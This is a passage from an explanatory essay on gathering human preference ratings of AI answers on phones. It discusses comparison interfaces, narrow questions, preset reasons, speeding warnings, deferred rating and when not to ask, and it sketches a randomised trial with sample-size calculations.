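Since reading takes most of the time, an app could show only the parts of the answers that differ. This is the change researchers have tested for comparing AI answers. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that uses a language model to break each answer into short claims. The interface links similar claims across the two answers, shows less relevant claims in paler gray, and highlights matching passages when the user moves the mouse over them. The user can still read the full answers.

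The researchers had 160 people each compare ten pairs of answers, five with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy, measured as agreement with an existing dataset's preferences, rose from 61.6% to 66.3%. By the earlier rule that a label's value depends on the square of the better answer's lead, labels at the higher accuracy are worth nearly twice as much as those at the lower. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.03), so the true gain could be much smaller. The interface also added about 18 seconds to each comparison, which is a lot in a short phone session.

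The trial also doesn't show that the interface helps hurried people. Participants had to use a laptop or desktop computer, and the researchers excluded anyone who took less than ten seconds per response. They also left out pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so the trial can't show whether the interface makes people rely less on length. On a phone, tapping would have to replace the mouse, and two columns of claims with links between them wouldn't fit.

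A simpler phone version might show one line from each painkiller answer, with the two maximum doses highlighted. The person on the bus could read that in seconds. But people would then judge only the selected lines. If those lines leave out a warning about kidney disease, users can't reward the answer that included it.

The company would also have to train the reward model only on the text people saw. If the app shows the first 50 words of each answer but the company treats the choice as a judgment of all 350, the reward model will learn to give whole answers high scores for good openings.

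### A narrower question

Another way to save time is to ask raters about one quality of the answers. "Which answer is easier to follow?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Which response do you prefer?" and might require less reading. The results from Trento fit this idea, though the tasks there differed in many ways besides clarity. There appears to be no published trial comparing narrow and general questions about AI answers on phones.

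It makes sense to ask users questions they can answer better than anyone else. Someone who asked about painkillers knows whether the reply covered what they wanted to know and whether it was too long to read on the way home. They probably don't know which maximum dose is right, which a pharmacist could judge much more reliably. The app could ask the user, "Did this answer your question?" and leave accuracy to an expert.

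A narrow question provides only part of what a reward model needs. An answer can be easy to follow and wrong, so a company that collects labels only on clarity would train the assistant to favor clarity over everything else. To avoid that, it would have to collect several kinds of judgment and decide how much each should count. With a general question, users weigh these qualities themselves, though not necessarily well.

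### Asking for a reason

If the app tells people beforehand that they will have to explain their choice, they have some reason to read before choosing. An unannounced request after the tap can help the company interpret the choice but can't make it more careful.

Written reasons suit paid raters at a computer, but preset tags alone are more realistic on a phone. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), professionals who compared pairs of slide presentations had to write one to three sentences and pick up to three preset tags. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that giving feedback already took more steps on phones, and that forms with several text boxes looked long enough to put people off. Most participants liked having a few preset reasons, and even those who preferred to write thought presets would help more people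 respond.

People can tap presets carelessly too, and presets can lead them to say things they don't mean. *FeedAIde* (2026) describes an iPhone tool that suggests what a user might want to report about an app and then asks follow-up questions. In a small test, people rated it easier to use than a plain text box (3.71 out of 4, compared with 2.86), but its suggestions matched what they wanted to say only about 30% of the time. A hurried person might accept a suggestion that is roughly right because correcting it takes longer.

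An optional comment field seems useful for the few people who want to say more. Young asked for one, and gave "Both were too similar" as an example of what he would write. But a company that relied on comments would mostly hear from people like him, who are unusually keen to give feedback.

### Warnings and pledges

An app can also tell people when they seem to be going too fast. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) reports six randomised experiments on such warnings, run between 2007 and 2010. When someone answered in less than 350 milliseconds per word of the question, a message asked them to make sure they had given the question enough thought and offered to let them go back.

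Warnings slowed people down. Among those who answered too fast at least once, people in the warning groups went on to do so on 10% to 24% fewer questions than people who got no warnings. One warning worked about as well as repeated ones, and few people quit. But slower answers weren't generally better. In the one experiment with known right answers, 22.6% of people in the warning group got at least six of seven arithmetic questions right, compared with 22.0% in the other group. Accuracy improved from 16.0% to 22.2% among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, though that was one of three education groups and the result was only just significant.

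A warning is even less promising for in-app comparisons. In the surveys, warnings mainly affected later questions, and an app user may not see another comparison for weeks. Survey respondents who went back and changed a hasty answer were no more accurate. Warnings would suit paid raters better, who have a whole batch ahead of them.

The threshold would also need to change. At 350 milliseconds per word, two 350-word answers would require just over four minutes. An average reader needs less time than that, so the app would warn people who had read everything.

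Conrad and colleagues also tested a pledge. At the start of one survey, they asked half of the people to commit to reading each question carefully, and 99% agreed. These people answered too fast on an average of 2.0 of the seven questions, compared with 2.4 for the others. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 38.8% among people with a degree, but not significantly among anyone else. A pledge takes little time relative to a paid session, but it would mostly be an extra step for someone making a single comparison on a bus.

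### Asking later

Some comparisons are too long for a short phone session, so the app could save them for later. A user might tap "Ask me later" and compare both answers that evening on a laptop, with a bigger screen and probably more time. By then, they might also know whether the advice had worked.

Nobody seems to have tested asking phone users to rate AI responses later on a computer. Many people would never come back, and those who did would probably be the keenest users. Some would have forgotten why they asked their question. It could also compromise privacy, since a question about someone's medication could appear on a computer they share with family or colleagues.

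Waiting for a computer would also leave out people who don't have one. Dutta and colleagues (2022) cite figures showing that 76% of Americans with incomes below $30,000 own a smartphone, but only 59% have a laptop or desktop computer. Letting people choose when and on which device to answer would be fairer. Most phone users in the Spanish survey experiment answered from home, so a later request on the same phone might be enough.

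### When not to ask

Sometimes it is best not to show a comparison. Young says ChatGPT showed him one late at night while he was discussing his father's Alzheimer's disease and end-of-life planning. He found it shocking and wants such tests kept out of conversations about death, trauma or distress.

He seems right about this, even if his reaction was unusually strong. Someone in that position came for help, and the app gave them a task. Their choice would also be hard to interpret, because they might pick the more comforting answer that night and want the more practical one the next day.

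To avoid such moments, a company needs software that recognises sensitive conversations, and the software will make mistakes. The company should set it to skip the comparison in doubtful cases, because a missed comparison loses the company one label and a badly timed one can hurt someone. Training the reward model still requires labels for answers to grieving people, but the company can get them from trained raters or from volunteers who agree in advance.

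The company also has good reason not to ask users to compare answers about medical safety. If the two painkiller answers give different maximum doses, at least one is probably wrong, and the app is showing both to someone who may be about to take the pills. Asking which one they prefer suggests that the safe dose is a matter of taste. The company would do better to check the answers first and show only one.

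Other users don't want to be asked at all. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user objects to testing the product for free and says they delete the chat whenever a comparison appears. OpenAI would lose very little by letting this user opt out, because it isn't getting a useful label from them anyway. If many people opted out, however, the remaining raters would be less representative.

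### A trial that would separate the phone from the hurry

A company or university could test fairly cheaply whether phones, hurry or both make ratings of AI answers worse. It would recruit people who own both a phone and a computer and randomly assign each person to one device and either a short time limit or none. All four groups would judge the same pairs of answers. For a pair of 150-word answers, which takes about 75 seconds to read, the limit could be 20 seconds.

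The researchers would need pairs in which they know which answer is better. They could have an expert put one serious mistake into a copy of a correct answer. They could then pad the correct answer in half of the pairs and the faulty one in the other half, so that length gives no clue to quality. They can then tell different kinds of carelessness apart by looking at two results together.

| Rater | Picks the better answer | Picks the longer answer |
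|---|---|---|
| Reads both and spots every mistake | 100% | 50% |
| Taps at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 100% |
| Always picks the shorter answer | 50% | 0% |

The last row matters because some phone users may choose short answers to avoid scrolling.

The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose people pick the better answer 60% of the time on phones and 63% on computers. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs

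n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 0.03² ≈ 4,100

independent comparisons. To compare phones with computers overall, the researchers can combine the two time limits, so they need about 8,200 in total. To compare the devices only among hurried people, they need 4,100 in each hurried group. Testing whether hurry does three percentage points more damage on phones than on computers takes about 33,000, because that depends on all four groups at once.

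These figures assume that every comparison is independent, which would require a different person for each one. If each person judges ten pairs and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs about 6,000 comparisons instead of 4,100, from 600 people. It should also include a few hundred different pairs, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd ones.

On pairs this difficult, a three-point drop in accuracy could mean a lot of carelessness. If attentive people are right 63% of the time and everyone else taps at random, accuracy falls to 60% only when 23% of people are tapping at random. On pairs that attentive people get right 90% of the time, the same share of random tappers would lower accuracy by about nine points, and about 230 comparisons on each side would be enough to detect the drop. It therefore makes sense to include easy pairs as well as hard ones.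 The hard pairs are still needed, because a hurried person may spot an obvious mistake at a glance and still miss a wrong dose.

Researchers should count everyone they assign to a device, including those who refuse or give up. Many people assigned to phones may refuse, as they did in Mavletova's survey experiment. If the least patient people drop out, phone users as a group will look more careful than they are.

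Even a well-run trial would rely on people who had agreed to rate answers about painkillers rather than people who wanted those answers. To study ratings in everyday settings, such as on a bus, the researchers could send each comparison as a notification at a random time of day and ask afterwards where the person was and what else they were doing. A company with its own app could also randomly vary the layout, the skip button and the wording of the question for real users who have consented. It couldn't assign them a device, but it could find out which version helps phone users pick the better answer.
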